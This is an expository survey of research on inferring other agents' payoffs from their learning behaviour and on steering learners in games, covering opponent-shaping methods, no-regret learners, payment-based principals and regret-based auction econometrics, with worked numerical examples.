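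Known features can also supply information that the updates lack. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a naive agent 2's steps do not reveal that agent 1's defection hurts it. But if the payoffs are years in prison and the observer knows how many years each outcome brings, it needs to infer only one weight, how much agent 2 dislikes a year in prison. If it also knows the learning rate, it can infer this weight from a single step towards defection. The same weight determines how much agent 2 suffers when agent 1 defects. An observer that gave each of the four outcomes its own weight could not infer this harm. The missing information comes from the choice of features, so a poor choice can make the inferred reward wrong.

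Other agents may also be shaping their opponents' learning. An observer that assumed naive learning would then mistake the effect of an agent's shaping term for part of that agent's reward.

A brief search found no method that recovers reward functions from the policy updates of several agents learning in the same game. Most multi-agent work infers rewards from expert demonstrations instead. In *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and Ermon (2019) recovered rewards that correlated highly with the true ones. They say the multi-agent case is difficult because it involves more complex notions of rational behaviour. *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* (2025) also learns from expert demonstrations.

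In two methods, the observer also takes part in the game. In *Non-cooperative Multi-agent Systems with Exploring Agents* (2020), an agent that knows its own reward keeps updating an estimate of each opponent's reward. It calculates how everyone would behave if its estimates were right, then adjusts them based on how that differs from the behaviour it has seen. It uses the opponents' accumulated behaviour as evidence, not the changes in their policies. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (2026), by Mao, Liu and colleagues, the observer learns another agent's reward and a policy for interacting with that agent at the same time, but the other agent is an expert.

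*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) uses the learning steps of multiple agents as evidence of their reward. The agents take turns following noisy gradients of the same reward, and an observer reconstructs it from the parameter values they pass through. Because the agents take turns and share a reward, none of them has to adapt to another agent's learning.

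## Predicting the learning step when the opponent's utility is unknown

Reward-recovery methods infer an agent's goal from its learning steps. An agent that only wants to shape another's learning can predict the next step from earlier ones without inferring the goal. *Opponent learning awareness and modelling in multi-objective normal form games* (Rădulescu, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2020) presents a version of LOLA that does this, designed for games in which every agent knows what the others receive but not how much they value it.

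### Known payoffs and private utilities

In a multi-objective normal-form game, the players choose their actions at the same time, and each combination of actions gives each player a list of payoffs, one per objective. Rădulescu and colleagues give the example of a team on a quest in an online game. The players can all expect the same experience points, loot and currency, but they may value them differently. Each player has a utility function u that turns its list of payoffs into a single number. The payoffs are common knowledge, but the utility functions are private.

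In the experiments, there are two objectives and both agents receive the same pair of payoffs (a, b), but they value it differently:

u¹(a, b) = a × a + b × b

u²(a, b) = a × b

For a fixed total, agent 1 wants one objective to get everything, and agent 2 wants the two to be equal.

Each agent applies its utility function to its average payoffs over many rounds. If the payoffs are (4, 0) half the time and (0, 4) the other half, the average is (2, 2), which is worth 8 to agent 1 and 4 to agent 2. Valuing each round separately would give 16 and 0. The difference disappears if the utility functions are weighted sums, but with other functions it can leave a game without any Nash equilibrium, as Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2020), in *A utility-based analysis of equilibria in multi-objective normal form games*, proved. One of their examples has these payoffs:

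| | Agent 2 plays left | Agent 2 plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays left | (4, 0) | (2, 2) |
| Agent 1 plays right | (2, 2) | (0, 4) |

Agent 2 can always balance the average by playing left as often as agent 1 plays right. Agent 1 can then unbalance it by playing only one action, so one of them always has a reason to change.

### Why the payoffs are not enough for LOLA

Let x and y be the probabilities that agent 1 and agent 2 play left. The average payoffs are 2(x + y) and 4 − 2(x + y), and putting them into the utility functions gives

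V¹ = 8 + 8 × (x + y − 1) × (x + y − 1)

V² = 4 − 4 × (x + y − 1) × (x + y − 1)

LOLA's update requires agent 2's gradient, −8(x + y − 1), and the rate at which that gradient changes with x, −8. The payoff table shows how the average payoffs change with y, but only agent 2's utility function, u², determines whether agent 2 prefers the change. If agent 1 assumed that agent 2 shared its own utility function, it would calculate a gradient of 16(x + y − 1), which has the wrong sign. The table looks the same to both players, so agent 1 could not detect this error from it.

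### Fitting a function to the opponent's steps

Rădulescu and colleagues have agent 1 estimate agent 2's policy by counting its actions over 100 interactions. Agent 1 divides the change between successive estimates by an assumed learning rate α:

observed gradient = (next estimate of θ² − current estimate of θ²)/α

Agent 1 then fits a Gaussian process to the 50 most recent observations. A Gaussian process is a statistical method for fitting a smooth function to noisy data without choosing a formula for the function in advance. To predict the value at a new point, it combines the values observed elsewhere and gives the most influence to those observed nearby. It also calculates how uncertain each prediction is. Here a point z is a pair of policies, (θ¹, θ²), and the similarity of two points is

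k(z, z′) = exp(−½ · Σᵢ dᵢ × dᵢ)

where dᵢ is the difference between their i-th parameters divided by a length scale. A longer length scale makes the fitted function smoother. The prediction is

μ(z) = Σₜ wₜ · k(z, zₜ)

where the sum covers the observed points zₜ, and the method chooses the weights wₜ to fit the observed gradients while allowing for noise.

Agent 1 uses this prediction where LOLA would use agent 2's true gradient:

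new θ¹ = θ¹ + δ · ∂/∂θ¹ V¹(θ¹, θ² + α · μ(θ¹, θ²))

For a small step, the shaping term is δα · ∂V¹/∂θ² · ∂μ/∂θ¹, so the slope of the fitted function replaces the mixed second derivative of V². Rădulescu and colleagues do not write out this slope, but agent 1 has to differentiate through the fitted function to shape its opponent. If agent 1 held the predicted policy fixed, it would only anticipate the next step, as a LookAhead agent does.

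The assumed learning rate α matters less than in LOLA. Agent 1 divides the observed steps by α and later multiplies the prediction by α, so an error in α largely cancels out.

The two-action game shows how well this can work. Suppose the policy parameters are the action probabilities themselves, agent 2 plays left half the time, and agent 1 has observed noiseless gradients of 2 at x = 0.25 and −2 at x = 0.75. With a length scale of 0.5 and α = 0.05, the methods compare as follows at x = 0.6.

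| | True u² | Gaussian process | Assuming agent 2 shares u¹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2's gradient | −0.80 | −0.88 | +1.60 |
| Change in that gradient per unit of x | −8.0 | −8.5 | +16.0 |
| Agent 1's shaping term, times δ | −0.64 | −0.68 | +1.28 |

Two observations give agent 1 a shaping term close to the true one. Agent 1 learns, without estimating u², that agent 2 will resist any imbalance.

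### Results in games with equilibria

Rădulescu and colleagues tested five games, running 30 trials of 3,000 episodes for each pairing of methods.

| Game | Actions per agent | Equilibria, with utilities for agents 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | left–middle (10, 3) |
| 2 | 2 | left–left (17, 4), middle–middle (13, 6) |
| 3 | 3 | left–left (17, 4), middle–middle (13, 6), right–right (10, 3) |
| 4 | 2 | None (the game above) |
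| 5 | 3 | None (Game 4 with a middle action added) |

The experiments compared five kinds of agent. Three use an actor-critic method, which learns the payoffs of the actions and follows the gradient of the agent's own utility. The simplest has no model of its opponent, the second (ACOM) estimates the opponent's current policy, and the third (ACOLAM) also predicts the opponent's next learning step with a Gaussian process. The other two are based on LOLA-DiCE. Multi-Objective LOLA is given the opponent's utility function and policy, while LOLAM estimates the policy and predicts the learning step with a Gaussian process.

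Modelling the opponent's current policy already made a large difference. *Opponent Modelling for Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Objective Normal Form Games* (Zhang, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2020) measured how often agents reached each outcome in Game 3, averaged over 100 trials.

| Who models the opponent's policy | Left–left (best for agent 1) | Middle–middle (best for agent 2) |
|---|---|---|
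| Neither | 26% | 65% |
| Agent 1 only | 71% | 17% |
| Agent 2 only | 19% | 74% |
| Both | 56% | 29% |

Each agent reaches its preferred outcome more often by modelling the other, whether or not the other models it. But agent 2 reaches its preferred outcome much less often when both agents model each other than when neither does. Some of the advantage of modelling may come from faster learning. Agents with an opponent model replaced their old payoff estimate with the latest payoff, whereas the others moved their estimate only 5% of the way towards it each time.

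Predicting the opponent's next learning step added little. Two ACOLAM agents behaved like two ACOM agents, and in Game 2 agent 1 could steer play towards its preferred equilibrium with either method. The methods differed only in Game 3, where agent 1 had a clear advantage when it used ACOLAM against ACOM, but not when the methods were swapped.

LOLAM did almost as well as Multi-Objective LOLA, which has full information. Two Multi-Objective LOLA agents reached the equilibrium in Game 1 at least 98% of the time, and one of the two better equilibria in Games 2 and 3 about 99% of the time. Rădulescu and colleagues report very similar behaviour from LOLAM, so the Gaussian process was an adequate substitute for the utility function. However, agents that did not predict learning steps also generally reached equilibria in these games. The five methods did not include LOLAM without its prediction,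 so the experiments can't show how much the prediction contributed.

LOLAM agents that looked several steps ahead were no better at getting their preferred outcome. Learning speed seemed to matter more. In Game 2, agent 1 used LOLAM and began to favour left, its preferred action, but switched to middle to match an ACOLAM opponent that learned faster.

### An equilibrium that favours one side

Rădulescu and colleagues consider the results in the games without Nash equilibria especially promising. In Game 4, two LOLAM agents each ended up choosing their actions with equal probability. In Game 5, agent 1 split its play between left and right while agent 2 played middle. The agents received no outside signal, but these outcomes approximate a correlated equilibrium, in which such a signal recommends an action to each player and neither gains by disobeying if the other obeys.

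This result is weaker than it appears. In Game 5, agent 1 gets (3, 1) when it plays left against middle and (1, 3) when it plays right. Each payoff gives it a utility of 10, and it cannot improve on the recommended action if it considers each recommendation separately. But the agents are supposed to value their average payoffs over all rounds. If agent 1 plays left and right equally often, its average payoff is (2, 2), which has a utility of only 8. It could get 10 by always playing left while agent 2 stays on middle. Rădulescu and colleagues made the same distinction earlier and proved that this game has no correlated equilibrium if the agents average over all the recommendations.

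The payoffs in Games 4 and 5 always add up to 4, so (2, 2) is the worst possible average for agent 1 and the best for agent 2. The actor-critic agents mostly settled on pairs of actions that give (2, 2) every time. Rădulescu and colleagues describe this outcome as favouring agent 2 and not meaningful. Both outcomes have the same value by the agents' own criterion. Predicting the opponent's steps changed which actions the LOLAM agents chose but apparently benefited neither of them.

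Modelling the opponent can even do harm in such games. Zhang and colleagues found that agents often acted on incorrect or outdated estimates of the opponent's policy. Careful tuning mostly removed the harm but did not produce a benefit.

### Where the fitted function fails

Away from the observed policies, the fitted function returns to its default value of zero, so agent 1 in effect predicts that agent 2 will stop learning. In the example with observations at x = 0.25 and x = 0.75, the true gradient at x = 1 is −4, but the fit gives −2.8, or only −0.09 with a length scale of 0.1. The Gaussian process's uncertainty would be high there, but the update uses only the mean prediction.

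Agent 1 also needs to have varied its own behaviour. If it had kept x constant throughout the last 50 observations, they would contain no information about how agent 2's steps depend on x, which the shaping term needs. Agent 1 could still anticipate agent 2's next step from how earlier steps had changed with y.

The observations are noisy too. If a probability near 0.5 is estimated from 100 actions, the standard error is 0.05, and the difference between two separate estimates has a standard error of about 0.07. At x = 0.6, an agent 2 with a learning rate of 0.05 would change y by only 0.04, so a single observed step would be mostly noise. The fit has to average over many steps, but older steps resemble the current situation less.

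### The utility function remains unknown

Even a perfect fit would miss any part of V² that depends only on agent 1's policy, so we could not tell from it whether an outcome is good or bad for agent 2.

In these games, agent 1 could fill some of this gap because it knows the payoffs. In Game 4, the average payoffs depend only on x + y, so V² can depend only on x + y as well. If agent 1 knows agent 2's learning rate and observes that its gradient is −8(x + y − 1), it can work out that

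V² = −4 × (x + y − 1) × (x + y − 1) + a constant

and that agent 2 loses whenever agent 1 creates an imbalance. This resembles the way LOGEL uses known features to infer reward weights. The Gaussian process does not use the payoffs, since it treats agent 2's steps as an unknown function of the two policies. That makes it more flexible, and Rădulescu and colleagues argue that it could also help against an opponent with a different learning algorithm. They suggest that an agent able to estimate another's utility function could predict whether it will cooperate or compete.

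### Later work on private utilities

In the group's next study, *Preference Communication in Multi-Objective Normal-Form Games* (Ropke, Roijers and colleagues, 2021), agents announced their intentions instead of having to infer each other's. They took turns committing to an action or a policy, to which the other agent could respond, but kept their utility functions private. Cooperative agents learned faster this way in games with equilibria. When self-interested agents could choose whether to communicate in games without equilibria, agent 1 eventually did so about 80% of the time and agent 2 about 20%. Ropke and colleagues explain that agent 2 was already getting its best possible payoff, (2, 2), so communicating could only put that payoff at risk.

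Other work studies the games themselves. *On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games With Vectorial Payoffs* (2021) looks for restrictions on the utility functions that guarantee an equilibrium. In *Learning in Multi-Objective Public Goods Games with Non-Linear Utilities* (2024), Orzan, Acar and colleagues gave agents different attitudes to risk and found that some combinations of preferences and uncertainty sustain cooperation even where competitive strategies are dominant. A brief search found no later method that reuses the Gaussian-process model of an opponent's learning step.

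*MOMAland* (2024), a set of benchmarks for multi-objective games with several learners, still lists private and conflicting preferences as an open problem. It notes that an agent may model its opponent's utility function to gain an advantage, which gives the opponent a reason to hide its preferences. An opponent that knew agent 1 was fitting a model to its learning steps could take a few misleading steps.

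## Steering a no-regret learner whose payoffs are unknown

A learner can lose payoff by taking misleading steps, because they may lead it away from its best actions. In *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) study what another player, which they call the optimizer, can achieve against a learner whose goal it does not know, if it can rely only on the learner keeping such losses small in the long run. The optimizer corresponds to agent 1 and the learner to agent 2.

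### Regret and the Stackelberg value

An optimizer and a learner play the same matrix game for T rounds. In each round, they simultaneously choose mixed strategies, x for the optimizer and y for the learner, which give a probability for each of their actions. Each then sees the other's strategy. Matrix A contains the optimizer's payoffs and matrix B contains the learner's, with rows for the optimizer's actions and columns for the learner's. The optimizer knows A but not B.

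The learner's regret after T rounds is

regret = (total payoff of its best fixed action against the same x₁, …, x_T) − (its actual total payoff)

A no-regret learner's total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so its average regret per round tends to zero. Standard algorithms have regret of the order of √T, or about 1,000 in a million rounds. The definition allows any update rule that meets this condition. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that a bystander can infer almost nothing about such a learner's goal. The optimizer has an advantage over a bystander because it chooses the actions the learner faces.

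The optimizer aims for its Stackelberg value, the most it can get by committing to one mixed strategy when the learner plays its best response. If the learner has several best responses, the definition uses the one that is best for the optimizer. The table shows two games that Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar use in a proof, with 0.1 in place of their small constant ε. Each cell gives the payoffs when the learner plays left and when it plays right.

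| Optimizer's action | Optimizer's payoffs, both games | Learner's payoffs, Game 1 | Learner's payoffs, Game 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0 | 0, 0.1 | 1, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0.1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

In Game 2, the learner does best by playing left against top and right against bottom. The optimizer does best when it plays bottom and the learner plays left. If the optimizer plays each action half the time, left and right are equally good for the learner, and the optimizer gets its Stackelberg value of ½ × 1 = 0.5 when the learner plays left. In Game 1, the learner always does better with right, so the optimizer does best by playing bottom, which gets it 0.1.

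### Steering with known payoffs

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) proved in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that, under mild assumptions, an optimizer that knows B can get almost its Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner. In Game 2, the optimizer can play top with probability 0.51 in every round. Left is then worth 0.51 to the learner and right 0.49, so each round of right adds 0.02 to the learner's regret. The share of rounds in which a no-regret learner plays right must therefore shrink to zero, and the optimizer's average payoff approaches 0.49.

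Many standard learning algorithms are mean-based, which means they rarely choose an action whose total past payoff is well below that of the best action. Deng and colleagues found games in which an optimizer can exploit this to get more than its Stackelberg value per round. It can't do so if the learner has only two actions, if the players' payoffs always add up to the same number, or if the learner has no swap regret, a stricter condition which requires that it could not have gained by replacing every use of one action with another. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) calculates an upper limit on what an optimizer can get against any no-regret algorithm, and shows that in some games the optimizer cannot reach this limit against a mean-based one.

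The basic guarantee holds only when there is one learner. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners in which the optimizer gets less than its Stackelberg value. All of these results assume that the optimizer knows the learner's payoffs.

### A learner that hides its payoffs

Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar prove that no optimizer can get its Stackelberg value from every no-regret learner in every game without knowing the learner's payoffs. The two games in the table are enough to show this, even if the optimizer knows it is playing one of them.

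Suppose the learner always plays right. In Game 1, the optimizer loses 0.1 every time it plays top, so an optimizer that does well there must play bottom in nearly every round. In Game 2, it sees the same behaviour from the learner, so it plays bottom there too and gets 0.1 per round when it could have had 0.5. The learner has no regret in either game, because right is the best response to bottom in both.

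The optimizer can test the learner by playing top for a while, but a no-regret learner can ignore a short test. In Game 2, the learner ought to respond by moving to left. Suppose the optimizer plays top for 1,000 rounds out of a million. A learner in Game 2 that keeps playing right misses a chance to gain 1,000, but its regret is zero because regret compares its total only with those of fixed actions. Always playing right earns 999,000, while always playing left would have earned 1,000. The optimizer could make the test longer, but if the test takes up a fixed share of the rounds, it loses a fixed share of its payoff in Game 1.

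A learner that always played right would not be a no-regret learner in Game 2, because it would do terribly against an optimizer that always played top. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar's learner therefore keeps a running total of what the optimizer would have lost so far if this were Game 1, and switches to a standard no-regret algorithm if the total reaches a threshold. The threshold is √(T · g(T)), where g(T) is an upper bound on the optimizer's expected loss in Game 1. An optimizer that does well in Game 1 is unlikely ever to reach this threshold. Even if the learner does switch, its regret up to that point grows more slowly than T.

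This is a worst-case result. The learner is designed to defeat one particular optimizer, and the design requires knowing how much testing that optimizer is willing to do. No ordinary learning algorithm behaves like this, but a learner would have good reason to, because in Game 2 it gets 1 per round by hiding its preference and 0.5 if the optimizer steers it successfully.

An optimizer that knew which game it was in could steer the learner in either, so the difficulty lies entirely in learning the payoffs. This difficulty disappears if the learner meets a stricter standard of regret. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar cite a result by Brown and colleagues that an optimizer can learn about and steer a learner with no adaptive regret, which means low regret over every stretch of rounds, not only over the whole game. If such a learner's regret could not exceed 1,000 in any stretch, and the optimizer played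 top for 10,000 rounds in Game 2, the learner would have to play left at least 9,000 times. The same test in Game 1 would lower the optimizer's total payoff by only 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,000.

### What the optimizer has to recover

The optimizer only needs to know which response is best for the learner against each mixed strategy, not the whole matrix B, because the learner's payoffs affect the optimizer only through the learner's responses. In Game 2, left is best if the optimizer plays top at least half the time, and right is best otherwise. Within each set of strategies that share a best response, the optimizer finds the strategy that gives it the highest payoff when the learner plays that response. It then picks the best of these strategies.

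It may be easier to estimate payoffs than regions. In that case, the optimizer needs B only up to the relation

B = cB′ + μ1ᵀ

Here c is a positive number, μ is a list with one number for each row, and 1ᵀ is a row of ones. The formula multiplies all of the learner's payoffs by c and adds each row's number in μ to every entry in that row. Two matrices related in this way are payoff-equivalent. The learner cannot choose the row, so adding to a row changes its actual total payoff and the total for its best fixed action by the same amount, which leaves its regret unchanged. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar prove that any sequence of play with low regret under B also has low regret under B′. The optimizer generally can't tell B from B′ unless it knows something about the learner's algorithm.

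The prisoner's dilemma shows what this leaves out. The middle column gives the learner's usual payoffs, and the last column adds 5 to the second row.

| The other player | Learner's payoffs if it cooperates, defects | After adding 5 to the second row |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | −1, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Defects | −3, −2 | 2, 3 |

With either matrix, the learner gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other player does. A no-regret learner can therefore follow the same path in both cases. But the other player's defection lowers the learner's payoff by 2 in the original game and raises it by 3 in the altered game. This difference is the matrix version of the function g(θ¹) in the earlier example, which affected agent 2's welfare but none of its learning steps.

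This gap doesn't hurt an optimizer that seeks only its own Stackelberg value. Defecting is always best for the learner, so the optimizer should defect too and accept −2, whatever the learner's payoff from that outcome. The gap matters to an agent that wants to help the learner, avoid hurting it, or predict what it would do in another game.

One such game is the repeated version, where retaliation can make the added amount affect the learner's incentives again. Suppose the other player commits to tit-for-tat and the learner chooses a policy for many rounds. Under the original payoffs, always cooperating earns −1 per round and always defecting earns about −2, so the learner will come to prefer cooperation. Under the altered payoffs, always defecting earns about 3, so the learner will come to prefer defection.

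This works only if the learner accounts for its influence on the other player. The usual definition of regret holds the other player's past choices fixed, so a learner that minimises it from round to round has no incentive to avoid provoking retaliation, even against tit-for-tat.

### Keeping away from the boundary

Even if the optimizer knows the regions perfectly, it should not play its exact Stackelberg strategy. That strategy usually lies on a boundary where the learner is indifferent between two responses, one of which may be much worse for the optimizer. In Game 2, a learner facing an even mix of top and bottom can play right in every round without regret, and the optimizer then gets 0.05 instead of 0.5.

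Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar call the solution pessimism. The optimizer gives up a little of its ideal payoff to play a strategy against which the response it wants is strictly better for the learner. A larger margin lowers the optimizer's payoff in every round, but it also adds more to the learner's regret each time the learner departs from that response, so the learner can depart fewer times within its regret bound. The table shows this trade-off in Game 2 over a million rounds, where the optimizer plays top with probability ½ + m and the learner's regret can reach 1,000.

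| Margin m | Loss from the margin itself | Rounds in which the learner can afford right | Largest loss from those rounds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 500,000 | 224,550 | 225,550 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 22,050 | 32,050 |
| 0.015 | 15,000 | 33,333 | 14,550 | 29,550 |
| 0.05 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 4,050 | 54,050 |

With the best margin, the optimizer loses about 0.03 per round. In general, its total loss relative to the Stackelberg value is on the order of √(T · f(T)), where f(T) is the upper bound on the learner's regret. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar prove that an optimizer that commits to a single strategy cannot always improve on this rate, even if it knows B.

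If the optimizer has only an estimate of B, it widens the margin to cover the possible error. This adds a loss proportional to the error times the number of rounds, so an estimate that becomes accurate quickly enough is nearly as good as knowing B exactly. The proof excludes the case where one of the learner's actions is never strictly better than another, because no margin could make the learner prefer that action.

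### Learners that reveal their payoffs

Given the impossibility result, the optimizer needs to know something about how the learner updates. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar analyze two cases in which this knowledge lets the optimizer infer enough about the learner's payoffs to steer it. In both, the optimizer explores first and then commits to a pessimistic strategy for the rest of the game.

The first case is an ascent learner, which always moves towards a strategy that would have done better against the optimizer's last choice, unless it was already playing a best response. Suppose each player has two actions, and the learner's are left and right. The optimizer plays some mixture and checks whether the learner's probability of left rises in the next round. If it does, left is the best response to that mixture. The optimizer can then use binary search to find the mixture at which the best response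 switches, with each test taking two rounds.

Suppose the learner's payoffs are those of Game 2, except that it gets 2 instead of 1 for playing left against top. The boundary is then where the optimizer plays top a third of the time. The optimizer first tests top and bottom on their own. The learner responds differently to each, so there must be a boundary between them. The optimizer continues as follows.

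| Probability of top | The learner moves towards | The boundary lies between |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Left | 0 and 0.5 |
| 0.25 | Right | 0.25 and 0.5 |
| 0.375 | Left | 0.25 and 0.375 |
| 0.3125 | Right | 0.3125 and 0.375 |

Six more tests would narrow the interval to less than 0.001, for a total of 24 rounds. The search's length grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy, so nearly all of the optimizer's loss comes from the margin it must keep afterwards. With a suitable margin, the loss is again of order √(T · f(T)). An ascent learner cannot hide its payoffs as the learner in the impossibility proof does, because in Game 2 it has to move towards left when it is playing right against top.

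The method extends to an optimizer with more than two actions by running a separate search for each pair. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar leave open whether something similar works when the learner has more than two actions. The method also requires the optimizer to see the learner's probabilities. If it saw only the action the learner took in each round, it could not detect a rise in probability from 0.50 to 0.51 in a two-round test.

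The second case is a mirror-ascent learner with known step sizes. Mirror ascent is a family of update rules that includes multiplicative weights, in which the learner multiplies the probability of each action by exp(η × its payoff) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If the optimizer plays only row i, it can invert the update:

B(i, j) − B(i, k) = (1/η) · [ln(new yⱼ / new yₖ) − ln(old yⱼ / old yₖ)]

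This resembles Jacq and colleagues' recovery of rewards from a soft policy improvement, except that the optimizer chooses which part of the payoffs to examine. In the prisoner's dilemma, let η = 0.1 and suppose the learner starts by cooperating half the time. When the optimizer cooperates, the learner's odds of defecting rise from 1 to exp(0.1) ≈ 1.105. The optimizer takes the logarithm, divides by 0.1 and infers that defecting is worth 1 more than cooperating to the learner. It gets the same answer when it plays the other row by defecting. The altered payoffs would produce the same two answers, because rescaling the probabilities cancels any amount added to every payoff in a row.

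The learner's updates may be noisy, or the learner may add noise to hide its payoffs, so the optimizer plays each row many times and averages the results. It has to balance the losses from exploring longer against the losses from committing to a strategy based on a poor estimate. If the learner's regret over T rounds is on the order of √T, the optimizer's average loss per round shrinks on the order of 1/T^(1/4), so halving that loss takes 16 times as many rounds.

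As with α in Jacq and colleagues' method, a constant error in the step size changes only the scale of the recovered payoffs. An unnoticed change in the step size does more harm, as it did in the driver example. Suppose that in Game 2 the learner halves its step size after the optimizer has explored the top row. The optimizer correctly infers that left is better for the learner by 1 against top, but it thinks right is better by only 0.5 against bottom. It concludes that the learner will play left if top is played more than a third of the time, when the true threshold is half. It therefore commits to playing top slightly more than a third of the time. The learner plays right, and the optimizer gets about 0.07 per round instead of the 0.67 it expected.

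Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar prove these results but do not test them in experiments. They assume more about the learner in their two positive results than in the impossibility result, and they leave it to future work to determine exactly which learners can be steered.

### Paying the agents

An outsider who can pay the agents can succeed where the optimizer fails. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a principal who isn't a player watches agents play a game with unknown payoffs and pays them according to their actions. This lets the principal infer the payoffs of any no-regret learners without knowing their algorithms.

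If the payment for an action is raised until a no-regret learner switches to it, the payment at that point may not equal the difference in payoff, because the learner's behaviour depends on its whole history. If the agent has done better than every fixed action by a total of K, it can play any actions for about the next K rounds without breaking the no-regret condition.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues instead have the principal play against the agent. The agent tries to maximise its payoff plus the payment, and the principal tries to minimise the same sum. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the principal offers between 0 and 2 for each action, and the offers always average 1. After each round, it lowers the offer for the actions the agent favoured and raises the others:

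new p = the permitted list of payments closest to (p − η · x)

Here p is the list of payments, η is the principal's step size and x is now the agent's mixed strategy. Suppose the agent has two actions with payoffs of 0.8 and 0.2, and the principal first offers 1 for each. If η = 0.1 and the agent chooses the first action, the offers become 0.95 and 1.05. Over time they average about 0.7 and 1.3, so each action is worth 1.5 in total. The principal can infer from these offers that the first action's payoff is 0.6 higher than the second's, without ever seeing the payoffs.

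If an agent tried to hide its payoffs by always choosing the same action, the offer for that action would fall to 0 and the offer for the other would rise to 2. Because the agent's payoffs differ by at most 1, it would then lose at least 1 in every round by not switching. The optimizer had no such offers to adjust. Its only way to make hiding reduce the learner's payoff in Game 2 was to play top, which would badly hurt its own payoff if the game turned out to be Game 1.

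With several agents, the principal studies one at a time and sends that agent a special signal. It signals to the others which actions to take and pays them 2 for complying, which is more than they could gain by refusing. Zhang, Chen and colleagues assume that agents have low regret for each signal separately, so an agent can't use gains from rounds when others were under study to delay responding when its own turn comes. The number of rounds needed grows as a power of the number of possible action combinations. Halving the error takes four times as many rounds, and no method can improve on that rate. Total payments grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

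The principal can also learn the scale of an agent's payoffs, because it knows how large its payments are. An observer could then say that one agent cares twice as much as another about some choice, provided a unit of payment is worth the same to both. But the principal cannot learn any part of an agent's payoff that stays the same whatever that agent does. In the prisoner's dilemma, it would learn what each agent gains by defecting when the other cooperates and when the other defects. It would not learn whether the other's defection lowers the agent's payoff, because each payment depends only on the agent's own action.

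That is still enough for steering. Zhang, Chen and colleagues' principal uses the estimated payoffs to choose a combination of signals and payments that serves its own objective. It adds a small extra payment to cover errors in its estimates, much as the pessimistic optimizer keeps a margin. Its average result approaches the best a principal could guarantee if it knew the game from the start.

### Inferring what bidders want from their regret

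In some markets, an observer can only watch. For example, a search engine that auctions advertising positions sees every bid but doesn't know what a click is worth to each advertiser. Economists usually infer these values by assuming that bids are in equilibrium. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) assumes only that each advertiser has low regret.

An advertiser's payoff in these auctions is v times its probability of getting a click, minus what it expects to pay, where v is its value per click. The observer considers every fixed bid b′ that the advertiser could have used all along. Let ΔP(b′) be the increase in clicks that this would have brought and ΔC(b′) the increase in cost, both as averages over the whole period. The advertiser's average regret is at most ε if

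v · ΔP(b′) ≤ ΔC(b′) + ε

for every b′. Higher bids, which bring more clicks, set upper limits on v, and lower bids set lower limits.

Suppose that in every 100 searches a higher bid would have brought 4 more clicks for an extra $12, while a lower bid would have lost 5 clicks and saved $10. If the advertiser has no regret, a click must be worth between $2 and $3 to it. If its regret could be as high as $2 per 100 searches, the range widens to between $1.60 and $3.50. The method therefore gives a set of possible values for each level of regret.

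Sometimes no value per click is consistent with zero regret. If the higher bid would have cost only $8 more and the lower one would have saved $15, a click would have to be worth both at most $2 and at least $3. The smallest regret consistent with any value is about $2.22, at a value of $2.56 per click. Nekipelov and colleagues choose their single best estimate in a similar way, but they minimise regret as a share of the payoff from the best fixed bid.

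This approach avoids the impossibility result because it infers much less. The optimizer could not have used it to tell Game 1 from Game 2, since a learner that always plays right against bottom has low regret in both. In the auction, only one number is unknown. The observer knows the form of the payoff, much as LOGEL assumes known reward features, and it knows the costs in dollars, which fixes the scale. Competitors' changing bids also provide some of the exploration, since the advertiser must respond to different conditions.

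Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to a week of data from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. They chose nine accounts in one industry, each with many separate listings, that changed their bids often, up to several times an hour, and so were probably using software. On average, the advertisers bid about 60% of their estimated value. For around 30% of listings, there was a value at which the bids had almost no regret. For the rest, relative regret was spread fairly evenly up to about 40%, which Nekipelov and colleagues take as a sign that the advertisers were still learning how to bid on them. They could not check the estimates because nobody outside the advertising companies knew the true values.

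In *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, Nisan and Noti (2016) could check regret-based estimates of players' values because they had assigned the values themselves. In their laboratory experiment, 120 people in groups of five bid in simulated advertising auctions, one per second for 25 minutes. Each player received a random value per click between 21 and 45 coins. The players changed their bids more and more often until the end, so they clearly did not settle into an equilibrium.

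Nisan and Noti estimated each player's value from the second half of the game. Under a payment rule that makes it best to bid one's true value, the regret-based estimates had a typical error of 23.4%, the same as averaging the player's bids. Under the rule search engines commonly use, the error was 25.5%, compared with 28.9% and 30.6% for two equilibrium-based methods. Only the difference from the method with 30.6% error was statistically significant. The weaker assumption of low regret did at least as well as the stronger ones, but none of the methods was very accurate.

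The errors were largest for the players with the lowest values. Players with the highest value lost less than 6% of what their best fixed bid would have earned, while those with the lowest lost more than half. The low-value players kept overbidding, apparently because they disliked ending up in the worst positions. This led the regret-based method to overestimate how much clicks were worth to them, by an average of 37% for the lowest value under the common payment rule. Because Nisan and Noti had assigned the values at random, the overbidding must have come from the players' situation in the auction and not from their character. Nisan and Noti's estimates improved when they averaged over many possible values, giving more weight to those with less regret, instead of choosing the value with the least regret.

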